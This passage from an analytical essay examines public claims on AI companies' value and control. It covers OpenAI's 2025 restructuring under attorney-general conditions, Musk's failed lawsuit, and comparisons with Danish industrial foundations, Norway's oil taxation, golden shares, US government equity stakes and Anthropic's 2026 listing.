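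Two public officials could contest the plan because the assets belonged to a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, wherever they are legally based. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

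In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI never conceded that it had broken the law, and in a letter to Bonta that month OpenAI (2025) said that it was meeting all its legal obligations and that many of the arguments in a petition against it would fail under a fair account of the facts.

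The reversal saved the charity's control but not the profit cap. Everyone with a claim on the subsidiary would get ordinary shares, with no limit on what they could earn.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object, on conditions that the California Attorney General (2025) set out in a signed memorandum:

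- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The foundation must approve any change to the company's mission, a sale of the company or its material assets, and most new shares that would vote on directors.
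- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, the loss of its power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

The foundation's special powers come from a share class called Class N, which is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N. The memorandum requires the foundation's consent to any charter change that would disproportionately harm these shares, including a change made through a merger, which supermajority locks often don't cover.

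The duty to consider only the mission is also much stricter than the ordinary rule for a benefit corporation. Directors don't have to balance the public's interest against lost sales when they delay a model for safety reasons, and they can't defend an early release by citing the profits.

The weakest point is that the foundation's directors can choose to give up the Class N shares. The foundation must first notify California's attorney general, who cannot veto the decision and would have to go to court to stop it. The attorney general could have as little as three weeks to study a change in control of a trillion-dollar company, but may hire experts at the foundation's expense. A notice that omits material facts does not count.

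Such lawsuits can succeed. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* compares OpenAI with Hershey, the chocolate maker controlled by a charitable trust. When the trust tried to sell Hershey in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to block the sale, and the trustees abandoned it.

The promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California does not apply if it would conflict with the mission or the directors' legal duties.

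#### The same people on both boards

A foundation can supervise a company only if its directors are willing to disagree with the company's directors. In October 2025 OpenAI's foundation had eight directors, including Altman. Seven of them also sat on the company's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and one of those seven was due to leave it within a year. The eighth, Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

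Even after that change, six of the foundation's eight directors would also sit on the company's board. Overruling or replacing that board would take a majority of five votes, at least three of which would have to come from its own members. Weissman called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business.

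The legal powers are broader than that, and the charity once dismissed the chief executive, but the criticism is fair when applied to the boards. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but separate boards serve no purpose if the supervisor and the company always agree. The memorandum's remedy is yearly training for the directors who serve on both boards, which the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide.

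### The foundation's shares and warrant

The foundation received 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The agreement also lifted long-standing limits on OpenAI's ability to raise capital, according to Fortune (2025).

Two funding rounds have diluted the foundation since then. OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of new commitments in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and the company raised a reported $15 billion in November at $1.25 trillion. If the foundation bought no new shares:

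26% × (1 − 122/852) × (1 − 15/1,250) ≈ 22%

That stake would be worth about $275 billion, more than double its value a year earlier. The calculation leaves out shares that OpenAI issued to staff or used to buy other companies, so the true percentage may be lower. Current and former employees also sold about $7 billion of shares, as Insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO* reports, but these were existing shares, so the sale did not dilute anyone.

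The foundation's own spending could reduce its stake further. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced a $25 billion programme for health research and protection against AI's risks. Unless the company pays large dividends, the foundation will have to sell shares or borrow to fund it. Selling $25 billion of stock at November's valuation would cut its stake by two percentage points. If OpenAI also issued 5% of its shares to the government, as Altman has suggested, the foundation would be left with about 19%. Neither step would affect its power to appoint directors.

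#### How the warrant works

The foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. That requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. Because it keeps issuing shares, it would have to be worth even more than that. The share price appears to have roughly doubled already, based on 2026 valuations.

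OpenAI says the foundation will receive more shares the further the price is above the target when the warrant expires. On that description, only the price in 2040 counts, so if the shares rose twentyfold by 2035 but fell to nine times their original price by 2040, the foundation would get nothing from the warrant. OpenAI has not said how many shares the foundation would receive at any given price, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the lost upside the warrant restores.

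The foundation's tax filing gives a rough idea of its worth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, lists $140.2 billion of equity at the end of 2025 and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. Those rights are probably the warrant, in which case their value is an estimate of what they might one day bring in, and the foundation cannot spend it. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

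### Would the charity have done better under the cap?

Suppose that capped investors and staff could take at most C in total, and that the company is worth V. Under the cap, the charity gets nothing until V exceeds C and everything above it afterwards. Under the new structure it gets 26% of V, whatever V is. The charity does better under the cap when:

V − C > 0.26V, or V > C/0.74

OpenAI never published its total cap. If C was $1 trillion, the two arrangements are equal at a value of about $1.35 trillion.

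| Value of the company | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The answer depends heavily on C. If C was $300 billion, the turning point was $405 billion, and OpenAI's valuation had already passed it when the charity exchanged its claim. If C was $3 trillion, the turning point is above $4 trillion, and the charity may never regret the exchange.

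The example leaves out the warrant, dilution of the 26%, and the increase in C as new investors arrive and the caps rise. It also leaves out timing. The charity can sell some shares now but might have waited decades for profits above the cap. Most importantly, the example assumes the company would be worth the same under both arrangements. If OpenAI could not have raised $122 billion with a cap in place, it might have built less computing capacity and lost customers to rivals.

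Uncertainty about OpenAI's future makes the cap more valuable to the charity. The company's valuation of $1.25 trillion is an average of many possible outcomes, and the charity's right to the excess would have been worth most in the best of them. Suppose OpenAI has a 10% chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance of ending up at about $278 billion. The average is $1.25 trillion, which is below the turning point in the table. But with C at $1 trillion, the charity's claim under the cap has an expected value of $900 billion, compared with $325 billion for a 26% stake.

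Investors wanted the cap removed because, on the same numbers, removing it raised the value of everyone's claims except the charity's from $350 billion to $925 billion on average. A company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars can offer investors far more if it first persuades the charity to give up its largest possible payoffs.

The attorneys general considered the price. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, and Bonta's agreement relies on the transaction being financially fair or reasonable to the charity. But neither the memorandum nor Jennings's announcement gives the calculation, so the public cannot check how much the charity received for the outcomes in the bottom rows of the table.

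### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, claiming they had broken their promise to run a charity. By the trial, he wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the charity, remove both men and undo the restructuring. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

The trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports.

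Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI failed because he sued too late, so the court never decided whether the company had betrayed its mission. California allows three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he concluded only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion, that the charity was being stolen. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had known about the plans for a for-profit company since 2017 and had wanted one himself. The jury found that he knew about OpenAI's conduct as early as 2021.

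This rule is awkward for anyone protecting a claim that weakens gradually. OpenAI moved from gifts to capped investment to ordinary shares over ten years. The early steps may look harmless, and a donor who objects to them will have little damage to show. By the time the damage is obvious, it may be too late to sue over those steps.

There was also a dispute about whether the charity had lost anything. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company, and one argument at the trial was that it had created great value for the nonprofit. A charity that owns a fifth of OpenAI is certainly richer than one that owns all of a small laboratory, but that is a better answer to a complaint about money than to one about the mission.

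In mid-August, claims about competition were still pending and the judge had appointed a mediator for the whole dispute, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Musk had asked for an early final judgment on the charity claims so he could appeal at once, but the court had not yet granted it. Gonzalez Rogers has suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the jury's finding was about facts.

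Evidence from the trial may matter more to the attorneys general than to Musk. The Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, argues that the evidence suggests OpenAI withheld important facts from Bonta. It also says that messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives raise the question of whether Microsoft hand-picked OpenAI's board. The group opposes the restructuring, and no court has accepted its accusations. But Bonta's agreement not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts, so proof of a serious omission would give him grounds to reopen the matter.

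### Companies that changed their benefit status

xAI, the company Musk founded in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, also gave up a commitment to the public. It began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form much like Delaware's, and had ended that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. CNBC reported the change more than a year later. Nevada law requires a two-thirds vote, which is a small obstacle in a private company with a dominant founder. No charity or trustee had a right to object.

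xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month, although there is no public evidence that investors had asked for the change. It has since merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) notes that the Saudi company Humain, which had put $3 billion into xAI, expected its investment to become SpaceX equity. An investor can negotiate for its rights to carry over in a merger. A benefit corporation's public purpose has no holder who could do the same.

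Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, held a certificate from B Lab, a non-profit that assesses companies' social and environmental conduct. It was never legally a benefit corporation, though it is often cited as a company that dropped that status. B Lab required certified companies to adopt the legal form where their state offered it. Etsy listed as an ordinary Delaware corporation in 2015. Two years later, after investors had pressed it to cut costs, its board replaced the chief executive, and the company let the certificate lapse instead of converting. Converting would have required two-thirds of the outstanding votes at the time, while letting the certificate lapse required no shareholder vote.

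In February 2021 Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a public benefit corporation. About 99% of the votes cast favoured the change. Delaware had dropped its requirement for a two-thirds vote the year before. Veeva was profitable and did not need new capital, so its shareholders could support the conversion without worrying about the next funding round.

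The three cases are too few to show how often benefit status survives, and only xAI resembles a frontier laboratory. But they show that the status has little protection by itself. Anthropic kept its benefit status when it listed, with the trust's directors as the main protection for that status.

### Denmark's industrial foundations

Some Danish foundations have kept control of large companies for generations while outsiders supplied much of the capital. A company's founder or the founder's family irrevocably gives a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners. Its charter usually requires it to look after the company and to spend surplus dividends on causes such as research. The state supervises the foundation, and its board needs official permission to change the charter.

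The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company of the same name through a holding company, Novo Holdings. Novo Nordisk has A shares, which never trade, and B shares, which anyone can buy. Each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, about 24% of the total, and B shares that make up roughly another 4%. Its share of the votes is therefore:

(24 × 10 + 4) ÷ (24 × 10 + 76) ≈ 77%

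The Novo Nordisk Foundation has 28% of Novo Nordisk's economic value and more than three-quarters of its votes. For every 100 shares that exist today, the company could issue another 172 B shares before the foundation's votes fell to half. By then the foundation's share of the profits would be about 10%. Dilution can therefore end the A shares' control, unlike that of OpenAI's Class N, but only after a very large amount of fund-raising.

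The foundation has used its votes to change Novo Nordisk's board. In October 2025, after a disagreement with the foundation over how quickly to renew the board, the chair and six other directors announced they would leave. The foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became the company's chair the following month. OpenAI's charity also used its control to remove a leader, but had to reinstate him within days. Unlike OpenAI's staff, Novo Nordisk's staff had no offer of jobs from a single rival, and the company did not depend on investors to fund its next year of spending.

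Carlsberg is a closer example of a company that outgrew its ownership structure. The Carlsberg Foundation once had to own more than half of the brewer's shares, so the company could issue new stock only if the foundation bought its part or already held more than the minimum. In 2007 the foundation changed its charter to require only a quarter of the shares, along with a majority of the votes. The next year Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner, then around $6 billion, to help pay for its part of the brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation gave up its guaranteed majority of the profits but kept control.

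#### What the studies found

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and three colleagues, compares foundation-owned Danish companies with others. The foundations kept their stakes longer and replaced managers less often, and their companies borrowed less and survived longer. According to a widely quoted figure from this research, about 60% of foundation-owned companies reach the age of 40, compared with 10% of other companies.

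That gap probably overstates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders tend to give a foundation a company that has already succeeded, so businesses that fail early are rarely counted as foundation-owned. Many other companies stop existing separately because they are taken over, which a foundation can prevent by refusing to sell. Part of the difference in survival therefore simply reflects the fact that foundations keep control.

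Foundation ownership does not seem to reduce profits. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those owned by foundations did at least as well on risk-adjusted share returns, accounting profits and market value relative to assets. This is good evidence that a company can prosper without profit-seeking owners in control. However, ownership was not randomly assigned, and a few very successful companies make up much of the foundation-owned group, so the study is weak evidence that a foundation takeover would improve a struggling company.

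*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, by Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen, contains the finding most relevant to OpenAI. It measured how separate 113 Danish companies were from the foundations that owned them between 2003 and 2008, for example by whether the same people ran both. The more separate companies performed better. The separation may not have caused the better results, because a well-run company may find it easier to keep the two apart. Still, OpenAI's overlapping boards put it at the end of the scale where the Danish companies did worse.

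The Danish record also comes from businesses that could grow more slowly than AI companies. Novo Nordisk paid for most of its expansion from profits and spent years buying back its own shares. OpenAI lost more in one quarter of 2026 than Carlsberg raised for its largest acquisition. Nobody has yet tested whether a foundation can keep effective control of a company that would run out of money without new investors.

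### Why some claims lasted

The OpenAI charity kept control but lost the profit cap. These two claims are useful to compare because they had the same holder, the same public supervisors and the same investors pressing for change.

| Claim | Who had to agree to end it | Who could challenge that from outside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charity's right to profits above the cap | The charity's board | Two attorneys general | Exchanged for 26% and a warrant |
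| OpenAI charity's power to appoint directors | The charity's board | Two attorneys general | Kept |
| xAI's benefit status | The shareholders | Nobody with a clear right | Ended by May 2024 |
| Etsy's certificate | Etsy itself | Nobody | Lapsed in 2017 |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation's voting majority | The foundation's board | Danish foundation authorities | Kept |

Having a separate holder for the claim made the biggest difference. xAI and Etsy had made their commitments to no one in particular, so the companies and their shareholders could end them without negotiating. OpenAI had to bargain with a charity, and two officials made sure that the charity received something.

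The charity's two claims ended differently because of what the investors needed. They were paying for uncapped profits, but most could tolerate a charity that appointed the directors, particularly after the events of 2023 had shown how hard it was to use that power against investors. Carlsberg's foundation made a similar exchange when it accepted a smaller guaranteed share of the profits and kept its votes.

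A public claim on a company's profits is easier to buy out lawfully than a public power over what the company does, because it is easier to price. An official can ask a bank whether 26% of a company is a fair exchange for an uncertain right to future profits, and approve the deal if the bank says yes. It is much harder to decide what price would compensate humanity for losing the power to stop a dangerous model. Anyone who wants a claim on profits to last should therefore say in advance who may sell it, who must value it and whether the public will see the valuation.

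OpenAI's next large test will probably be a stock-market listing, which the company expects in 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine. New shareholders may want a vote on directors, and the company will again need money. The foundation can refuse them that vote, but most of the people who would make the decision also sit on the board that wants to raise the money.

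## Whether a public claim discourages investment

A government could take half of the proceeds from every investment without discouraging investors, as long as it also paid half of the cost. Suppose an investor puts 100 into a project and gets back 130, a return of 30%. If the state pays half the cost and takes half the proceeds, the investor puts in 50, gets back 65 and still earns 30%. If the state pays none of the cost and takes the same half of the proceeds only after the project succeeds, the investor puts in 100, gets back 65 and loses 35%.

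An ordinary tax on profits falls between the two, because it lets the investor recover the cost before the state takes anything.

| Arrangement | Investor puts in | Investor gets back | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public claim | 100 | 130 | 30% |
| State pays half the cost, takes half the proceeds | 50 | 65 | 30% |
| State takes half the profit | 100 | 115 | 15% |
| State takes half the proceeds and pays nothing | 100 | 65 | −35% |

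The treatment of losses matters more when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a project costs 100 and has an even chance of returning 260 or nothing, so the average is still 130. If the state takes half the profit but ignores losses, the investor keeps 180 after a success and nothing after a failure, an average of 90, so the project is no longer worth doing. If the state also refunds half of any loss, the average rises to 115. A company as large as Google gets something like that refund automatically, because it can deduct a failed project from its other profits. A start-up with a single product can't, so a tax without refunds favours established companies over new ones.

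The proposals for AI companies differ widely in how much they would discourage investment. A government that buys shares at the market price is an ordinary co-investor and does not change the other owners' returns. A gift of 5% of a company's shares costs the existing owners 5% once, and later investors pay a price that allows for it. Under a windfall clause, the public shares in profits above a threshold but not in losses, though the expected cost is low for a company that will probably never reach that threshold.

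The effect of the Sanders bill's 50% transfer would depend on where a company got its money. Once the fund owned half of a company, it would bear half the cost of any project paid for out of profits, so those projects would be as attractive as before. Projects funded by selling new shares would become less attractive, because the fund would receive a free share for each one sold. If the company raised 100 for a project worth 130, the new investors would need shares worth 100 and the fund's half would gain 65, leaving the existing private owners 35 worse off. They would break even only if the project were worth 200. The rule would be a much smaller problem for a profitable chipmaker than for OpenAI, which depends on outside capital.

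### Why investors may not believe in a one-time taking

If a government takes half of a company without warning, it can't discourage investments the company has already made, such as its data centres and models. This is the attraction of a one-time levy. But the same reasoning will apply equally in ten years, when there is more to take, so investors will want to know how likely a second levy is.

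Suppose they see a chance *p* that the government will take half of a new investment before it pays out. A project that would have returned 130 now returns, on average:

130 × (1 − *p*/2)

With *p* at 20%, that is 117. For investors to expect 30% as before, the project would have to return about 144 if left alone, so they would turn down projects that would return between 130 and 144. For assets that last many years, even a small yearly risk adds up. A 5% chance each year of losing half reduces the average value of a payment ten years away by 22%. An investor who used to need a 10% yearly return would now need about 12.8%.

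Calling the transfer "one-time" is also misleading for anyone who invests in a start-up. OpenAI would make its main transfer once, at the beginning. A new company would make its own transfer when its AI sales passed $200 million a year. Its investors would know that from the first day, so the last row of the table would apply to them. Founders might respond by selling the company early, keeping sales below the threshold or starting somewhere else.

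The worry about precedent also applies to much smaller stakes. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), a research note for large investors, treats the American government's 10% stake in Intel and Altman's offer of 5% of OpenAI as steps towards a general policy of taking equity in return for official goodwill. It suggests that semiconductor companies, drug makers and stock exchanges could be next, though the firm guesses there is only a 10% chance that such deals will spread beyond AI within one to two years.

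A small public stake may also reassure investors. Universal Asset Owners argues that a company part-owned by the public would be harder to attack and to tax punitively. Shareholders who give up 5% of their holdings come out ahead on average if doing so removes a more than 10% chance of losing half their value. They gain no protection if the next government keeps the 5% and asks for more, and no contract with the current administration can rule that out.

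### Norway's 78% tax on oil profits

Norway has taken 78% of the marginal profit from its oil and gas since 1992, and companies have kept investing there. Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, an official account, explains how the rate works. Companies pay the ordinary 22% company tax and a special tax of 71.8%, but they deduct the ordinary tax before calculating the special one. On each 100 of profit they therefore pay:

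22 + 0.718 × (100 − 22) ≈ 78

Under the special tax, a company deducts the full cost of an investment in the year it spends the money. If it has no income to deduct the cost from, the state pays it 71.8% of the resulting loss the following year. The special tax on its own therefore works much like a partnership in which the state has a 71.8% share. A company that spends 100 bears 28.2 of the cost. If the project brings in 130, the company keeps 36.7, which is a 30% return, the same as before tax. The official aim is that any project worth doing before tax should still be worth doing after it.

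The ordinary company tax is less generous, because companies spread the deduction for an investment over six years. This delay matters more to them than to the state. Kvadsheim's *Petoro is more than a tax* cites a 2018 estimate that oil companies generally required a return of 13–14% a year, while the state used 7% for offshore investments. A deduction of 100 spread over six years is worth about 74 today at a rate of 14%, and 85 at 7%. Letting companies deduct everything at once is therefore worth more to them than it costs the state. The Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *New tax regime* credits an earlier reform, which let companies start deducting before a field came on stream, with stimulating activity for the same reason.

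#### The state as a partner in the fields

The Norwegian state also invests directly, owning part of many oil and gas fields, pipelines and onshore plants through the State's Direct Financial Interest, set up in 1985. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*, the state sets its percentage when it awards each licence, then pays that share of the costs and receives the same share of the income. At the end of 2024 it had interests in 183 licences. Reuters' *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b* (2026) reports that the portfolio was worth 1.41 trillion kroner and brought in 243 billion kroner in 2025.

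This is the co-investment example on a national scale. A private partner gets a smaller share of the field but earns the same pre-tax rate of return on its investment.

A state-owned company called Petoro, with just over 70 employees, manages the stakes. Kvadsheim notes that finance officials like to describe the arrangement as a kind of tax, but that Petoro can also vote and propose measures. Because Petoro pays no tax, it can push its partners towards projects that are profitable before tax instead of ones that merely suit their tax position. It is hard to establish how much difference this makes. The state held 73% of the large Gullfaks field from 1985 to 2001, but Kvadsheim can't say how that affected the field's management, because partners in a licence rarely disagree in public.

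#### The investment record

Norway's 78% tax rate on oil and gas profits does not by itself drive investors away. Companies invested 273 billion kroner (about $29 billion) in Norwegian oil and gas extraction and pipelines in 2025. That was 8.7% more than in 2024, according to Statistics Norway, and followed growth of 17% in 2023 and 22% in 2024. Companies expect to spend 266 billion kroner in 2026 and 237 billion in 2027, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norway's Oil and Gas Spending Outlook Shifts Toward 2027* (2026).

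The recent growth is weaker evidence for the normal tax system than it looks, though. Statistics Norway links it closely to temporary tax relief that parliament passed in 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand for oil. For every 100 kroner they invested, companies could deduct 124 from the income subject to the special tax. At the 56% rate then in force, this saved them 69 kroner, and deductions from the ordinary tax base saved another 22 over six years. The state therefore bore about 91% of the cost but took 78% of the income, so some projects that lost money before tax could make money after it.

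Companies hurried to submit development plans before the relief closed at the end of 2022. High energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably encouraged them as well. The state's share of the costs had changed, but the combined tax rate was 78% before, during and after the rush.

Even Norway has reduced its relief, cutting the extra deduction from 17.69% to 12.4% in its 2023 budget, according to Norwegian Petroleum. The change was modest and the government had a long record of stable rates, so investors could accept it without much concern. An American government that had just taken half of an industry would have no such record to reassure them.

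### Why AI profits are harder to claim than oil profits

AI companies can move to avoid a public claim more easily than oil companies can. An oil company that leaves Norway because it finds the terms too harsh has to leave the oil behind, and another company can apply for the licence. AI companies can put their next laboratory or data centre in a different country, and their researchers can join a foreign rival. The leading American companies depend on American customers, capital and power supplies, so few of them would move quickly. A claim would more likely affect where they and their competitors built next.

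Oil companies also earn unusually high returns because good fields are scarce. Norway can take most of that extra return and still leave enough to make drilling worthwhile. High AI profits may not last, since a competitor can train a similar model and charge less for it. Universal Asset Owners lists competition from Google and Microsoft as one reason to doubt that model developers' profits will last. If competition pushes returns down to the minimum that investors will accept, a public claim that shares none of the costs pushes them below it.

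Oil profits are also easier to measure. Companies often sell oil to their own affiliates, and they could lower their Norwegian tax by setting a low price. A council therefore sets a "norm price" for tax purposes, using information from the companies and the market. No such price exists for the right to use an AI model within a corporate group.

The largest practical difference is which companies are making losses. MojaNorwegia's *Norway with the fourth-highest result in history* (2026) reports a November assessment in which 18 companies owed 343.4 billion kroner in petroleum tax and ten others received 1.2 billion for their losses. The refunds cost Norway very little because most of its petroleum industry is profitable.

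If the United States refunded losses at Norway's rate of 71.8%, and OpenAI's tax loss matched its adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the Treasury would owe the company about $7.8 billion for those three months. The refund makes a high tax rate tolerable to investors, but here it would mean paying one of the world's most valuable private companies years before it owed any tax. Politicians who want a public share of AI's gains would find that hard to defend. If the government shared only the gains, the rate would have to be much lower than Norway's to discourage investment as little.

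### Measuring the cost of a golden share

A veto takes no money, so any cost to investors comes from the decisions it blocks or the buyers it deters. The largest estimate appears in Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a review for the European Commission. It cites a study by the economists Boardman and Laurin of 99 companies in several countries that governments had privatised by selling shares. In their regression analysis of shareholders' returns over the first three years, companies with a golden share returned between 53 and 62 percentage points less than those without one, after allowing for industry, country and the size of the sale.

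An effect that large is suspicious. Britain kept golden shares in its regional electricity companies and its water and sewerage companies, and investors in the country's electricity and water utilities still earned 116% and 76% respectively in three years. The estimate implies that they would have earned far more without the golden shares. The result therefore depends on how well the regression accounts for everything else that set these companies apart.

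Later returns are also a poor measure of a golden share's cost. Investors who dislike a veto should pay less for the shares at the start and then earn normal returns. Poor returns over the following three years suggest that the golden share turned out worse than buyers expected, or that the companies differed in some other way. An AI company could not use these returns to estimate how much less it would raise by selling shares subject to a veto.

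Oxera also ran its own tests, with weaker results. It compared six companies, including Volkswagen and the airport operator BAA, with similar companies in which the state had no special rights. Four did somewhat worse, at least on operating measures such as output per worker, while BAA and the Portuguese cement maker Cimpor did better. Some of the comparison companies were partly state-owned, and Oxera called its findings inconclusive.

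If a golden share lowers a company's value, its share price should rise when investors learn that the golden share will be removed. Oxera looked for such rises around court rulings and government announcements and found no clear reaction. BAA's shares gained slightly against the market around two such dates but had lost the gain within 20 days. Investors had often known for years that the rights were at risk, so prices may have already reflected the news, and the test could easily miss a real cost.

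The evidence on takeovers is much clearer. Britain's golden shares in its 12 regional electricity companies expired in 1995, and within two years all but one of the companies had been bought or had merged. The first bid for a water and sewerage company came two months after the golden shares in that industry expired. Buyers paid well above the market price, and shares in companies that had not received bids rose too. Oxera cites typical takeover premiums of 20% to 40%, so a veto that prevents bids can cost shareholders a lot of money.

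That finding is about a 15% limit on any one owner's votes, which is designed to stop takeovers. A veto over foreign buyers alone would still allow domestic bids. Hardly anyone could afford to bid for a company the size of Anthropic anyway, and the founders' 50.1% of the general vote already lets them refuse a bid.

American studies of ordinary takeover defences, reviewed by Oxera, found smaller effects. Share prices fell by about 2% when companies adopted such defences, and by 0.5% on average when new state laws made takeovers harder. At Anthropic's listing valuation, those falls would equal $30 billion and $7.5 billion. These figures may be better guides to the effect of a narrow veto than the 53 to 62 percentage points, though no government held the veto at any of the companies studied.

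All these studies measure returns, prices or takeovers, so the cost of capital (the return a company must offer to attract money) has to be estimated from them. In the simplest case, where a company's profits are steady, a 2% fall in its share price would raise a 10% cost of capital to 10.2%, which would stop few projects. If a vague veto cut the price by 20%, the cost of capital would rise to 12.5%.

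### What happened when Washington bought shares

Government shareholdings appear to have a better record in the studies than golden shares. Boardman and Laurin found higher returns where the state had kept more of the shares, but they suspected that governments had used inside knowledge to keep shares in the most promising companies, and they did not credit state control with the better results.

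The US government's recent stakes in companies produced large share-price gains on the day they were announced, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research (2026). The later record is mixed. Fortune (2026) gives figures for Intel and the rare-earth miner MP Materials up to late August, and the investment bank Jefferies follows Lithium Americas.

| Company | Change on the day | Change since |
|---|---|---|
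| MP Materials | +50% | +87% |
| Intel | +5.5% | More than +300% |
| Lithium Americas | +23.3% | Down by roughly half |

These price changes cover only three companies and are not adjusted for how their competitors did. Schaeffer's points out that Steel Dynamics, which has no government stake, was among the best performers on Wall Street over the same year. Small investors also rushed to guess which company would be next after the announcements, so part of the early gains may have been speculation.

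The deals brought the companies help as well as a new shareholder. The Defense Department put $400 million into MP Materials, and a company with the military as its largest owner can expect support in a bad year. At Intel, the government converted $8.9 billion of grant money into shares, so existing owners gave up part of the company for money it could have received without giving up any shares. Intel's share price still rose. Investors may have valued the certainty of getting the money, or hoped for further favours.

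Lithium Americas shows that the terms of a deal can matter more than the state's involvement. Jefferies explains that the government got its stake by restructuring an earlier loan, and that investors mostly saw the deal as dilution. The bank concludes that state ownership alone is a poor guide to where a share price will go. For AI companies, the American cases suggest that investors can welcome a public shareholder that brings money or contracts. They are much weaker evidence about a shareholder that brings neither, which is what a 5% gift or a 50% tax paid in stock would create.

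### What the orders for Anthropic's shares show

Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered in November 2026. The company had planned to sell 801.4 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but sold about 19% more, at $83. Buyers knew that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would choose most of the directors, that the founders would outvote them on nearly everything else, and that the company had just committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund.

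Investors financed Anthropic despite its trust. The company had raised $141.1 billion from private investors by the end of June, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and its later listing was the largest on record. This is evidence against the claim that investors will not finance a frontier laboratory unless they control its board.

The orders show that investors would tolerate this structure at $83 a share, but not how much it lowered the price. Measuring that would require the price of an identical Anthropic without the structure. If the structure made the company 10% less valuable, the shares would otherwise have sold for about $92, and the company would have been worth some $167 billion more. Buyers at $83 would have been just as keen, because the lower price had already compensated them for their weak position.

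The number of shares ordered is also an unreliable measure of demand. Bankers had warned that existing backers would come first and that some buyers would get fewer shares than they expected. An investor who wants 100 shares and expects to receive a seventh of any order has good reason to order 700. Other buyers had little choice about governance, because funds that track share indexes buy whatever joins the index. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that these funds would need about $19 billion of the stock, equal to nearly a quarter of the final offering.

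Anthropic was also the only frontier laboratory in which the public could buy a direct stake, so investors who disliked its trust could not buy a direct stake in a rival with ordinary voting rights instead.

Estimates of the company's value varied far more than any plausible discount for its governance, so a discount of 5% or 10% could go undetected. Figures of $2 trillion and $1.1 trillion had both circulated in the months before the listing, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* reports that some investors feared a regulatory crackdown by a Democratic Congress in 2027, so the price may also have reflected some political risk.

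The listing is even weaker evidence about whether claims on profits discourage investment. The trust takes no dividends, and investors lose money through it only if its directors make choices that reduce profits. Technology investors have long accepted founders who keep most of the votes, so they were used to lacking control. OpenAI's investors likewise cared more about removing the profit cap than about who appointed the board. Anthropic's 5% fund does cost other shareholders money, but it is a tenth of what the Sanders bill would take.

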